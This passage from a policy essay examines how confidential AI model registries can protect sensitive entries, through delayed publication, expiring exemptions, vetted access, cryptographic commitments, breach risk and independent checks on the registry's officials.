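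Delaying publication protects information that loses its value over time. The dates of a training run could reveal a coming product this year but be of no commercial interest in two years. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators and auditors immediately how an internal model is related to their public ones, and tell the public shortly afterwards. A delay does not protect the address of a building that Larkfield still uses. It also prevents the public from influencing a decision, since a warning about a model is of little use after the developer has replaced it.

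An expiry date on an exemption keeps a temporary reason from leading to permanent secrecy. Larkfield could hide the small building's address for two years and would then have to show that the danger still existed. But busy officials may renew every exemption without reading it, and a missed deadline could permanently expose someone who is still in danger. Commercial exemptions should therefore end automatically, but an exemption that protects a person or a building should end only after an official has reviewed it.

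### Totals and vetted readers

Officials can publish a total and let auditors check the figures behind it. A national total of AI chips would show whether the country was keeping an international promise, without showing how many each company owned. But a total can reveal individual holdings when it covers few companies. If nine developers hold 900,000 chips in January, and the total is a million in July after a tenth joins, anyone can work out that the newcomer has roughly 100,000, provided the others' holdings barely changed. If the total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

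Readers also have to trust whoever checked the numbers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a report on internal models is difficult to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. They point to a recent exercise where four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR examine the strongest models they use internally. The companies chose to take part, so an official audit would need legal power to demand the same access.

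Vetted researchers could read fields that are too sensitive to publish, with every search logged. The log would discourage misuse, but it could also reveal whom a critic is investigating, as in the EU's ownership registries, so an independent body should keep it. The main weakness is that an attacker can impersonate an authorized user. In early 2026 an attacker entered France's confidential registry of bank accounts by impersonating a civil servant, according to The Record's *Attackers breach France's national bank account database*. The French government said the attack had potentially affected 1.2 million of more than 300 million accounts.

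A daily limit on searches would have helped in France, where copying 1.2 million accounts at 200 a day would take more than 16 years. The same limit would hardly help an AI registry with 15 entries, because someone with one stolen password could read them all in an afternoon. Researchers could instead work on the registry's own computers and take away only results that staff had checked. This would slow down honest researchers, and anyone with access could still memorize an address.

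### Sealed entries that officials can open later

A cryptographic commitment lets a company keep a registry entry secret and prove later what it contained. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which someone posts a commitment publicly and later opens it to reveal the message.

A plain fingerprint would not hide a short field. Suppose Larkfield published the fingerprint of its chip total, and a rival guessed that the total was below a million. The rival could calculate the fingerprint of every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matched. An attacker could find an address the same way, using a list of every address in the country. Larkfield therefore attaches a long random number to the entry before calculating the fingerprint, which makes guessing impractical. It publishes the fingerprint and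 keeps the entry and the random number secret.

Two years later a court asks Larkfield how many chips it had. The company hands over the entry and the random number, and the court recalculates the code from them. If it matches the published code, the entry has not changed since Larkfield committed to it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls such a commitment hiding, because the code reveals nothing about the entry, and binding, because nobody can feasibly find a different entry and random number that produce the same code. A commitment to a model can also stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then selling another.

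Commitments can cover more than one field. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that developers make commitments throughout a training run. Inspectors could later match a saved copy of the model to the record and check any fragment of the training data.

A commitment shows that an entry has not changed, but Larkfield could commit to a false number on the first day, so inspectors would still have to count some chips.

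The method also requires an exact match. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), even small wording changes that keep the meaning give training text a very different fingerprint. Commitments may therefore suit precise items, such as dates and technical details, better than training text. Larkfield would have to file its entry in a fixed format, because "98,400" and "98400" produce different fingerprints.

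Someone also has to keep the original. Larkfield could claim to have lost the random number, and then nobody could open the entry. The scheme in *OVIG* (2026), which verifies training by repeating randomly chosen stretches of it, assumes that the company keeps the evidence available. The law would have to treat a lost entry as a false one.

Finally, opening an entry to someone reveals its contents to them. *OVIG* offers no privacy for data during a dispute, so Larkfield should open a sensitive entry only to a court or an inspector.

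Officials should collect a company's commitment to its model before they choose the test questions. The workflow in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* lets the company see the audit data before it commits, so it could adjust its model to pass those particular tests.

### A closed registry as a prize for hackers

A closed registry collects in one place what a thief would otherwise have to steal from many companies. The American government ran one for chemical plants, where companies described their stocks of dangerous chemicals, the weaknesses of each site and their plans to protect it. It also held details of workers and visitors so that officials could check them for links to terrorism. In January 2024 a hacker got into the system through a remote-access device, according to a letter to the companies from CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency. The hacker returned several times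 over two days.

CISA found no evidence that the hacker had taken anything, but it could not rule out that someone had read the files. The agency had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the hacker's reach, and officials should store any closed fields about AI developers the same way. Collecting less data reduced the harm a breach could do, but it also left CISA unable to warn the people who had been screened, because it had never collected their addresses.

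Other confidential collections fared worse. *Terabytes of data dumped on the dark web* (Sellers, 2026) reports that hackers attacked an American insurance regulator. *Thomson Reuters Court Software Breach May Have Exposed SSNs and Sealed Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the theft of court files, possibly including sealed ones, from a company that supplies software to courts. A registry's contractors therefore need to be as secure as its own staff.

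These breaches show that closed registries can still be breached, but closing a field protects it better than publishing it. Suppose a registry has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. It then has about a 40% chance of at least one in ten years, whereas a published field is exposed from the first day. If officials delete each entry after three years, the chance that a breach exposes it falls to about 14%. The chemical registry, by contrast, held records going back to 2007. Officials could keep a cryptographic commitment to each deleted entry, so that a company with its own copy could still prove what it had filed.

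Kolt and colleagues suggest splitting reports among agencies, so that cybersecurity information goes to one and information on biological risks to another. Suppose a thief needs both a site's address and its security plan, and each is held by a different agency. If each agency has a 5% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach rises to 9.75%, but the chance that both agencies are breached falls to 0.25%. This holds only if the breaches are unrelated, and two agencies that use the same remote-access device could lose their data in the same week.

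The best protection for the most sensitive details is to keep them out of the registry, as with a security plan that inspectors read only at Larkfield's offices.

### Who checks the officials

Officials who run a closed registry can overlook a dangerous filing, favour a company or use what they learn for political ends, and few people would know. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, the power and resources to act, and independence. One agency may not have all four. An intelligence service could probably guard Larkfield's entry but might have no power to fine the company, while a consumer regulator could fine the company but might not understand the test results.

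These qualities can also disappear after an election. Kolt and colleagues described reporting under President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked in January 2025. A closed registry would pass to the new officials with everything in it, including secrets that companies had entrusted to the previous government.

Publishing figures about the registry's work would let outsiders monitor the officials without reading the entries. Each year the office could publish how many developers filed, how many filed late, how many entries it checked on site, how many errors it found, and how many exemptions it granted and refused. A thief could learn nothing about Larkfield from these figures, but a reporter who saw that the office had granted every exemption request for five years would have reason to ask why. The figures would not show whether the checks were any good, so an independent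 inspector with full access should examine a random sample of the checks and publish the conclusions.

The office could also publish one combined fingerprint of all its closed entries every day. If an official later altered Larkfield's entry to hide a mistake, the inspector could compare the current files with the earlier fingerprint and find that they no longer matched. Restoring the original would still require a saved copy.

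The public depends on people inside the office to report failures that leave no trace in the files, such as an official reading a warning and doing nothing. The California report notes that laws in many places protect whistleblowers better in government than in private companies. But under the American ownership law, anyone who leaked an entry could face years in prison. An AI registry needs penalties for leaks too, with an exception for employees who report a failure to the inspector or to lawmakers cleared to see the entry.
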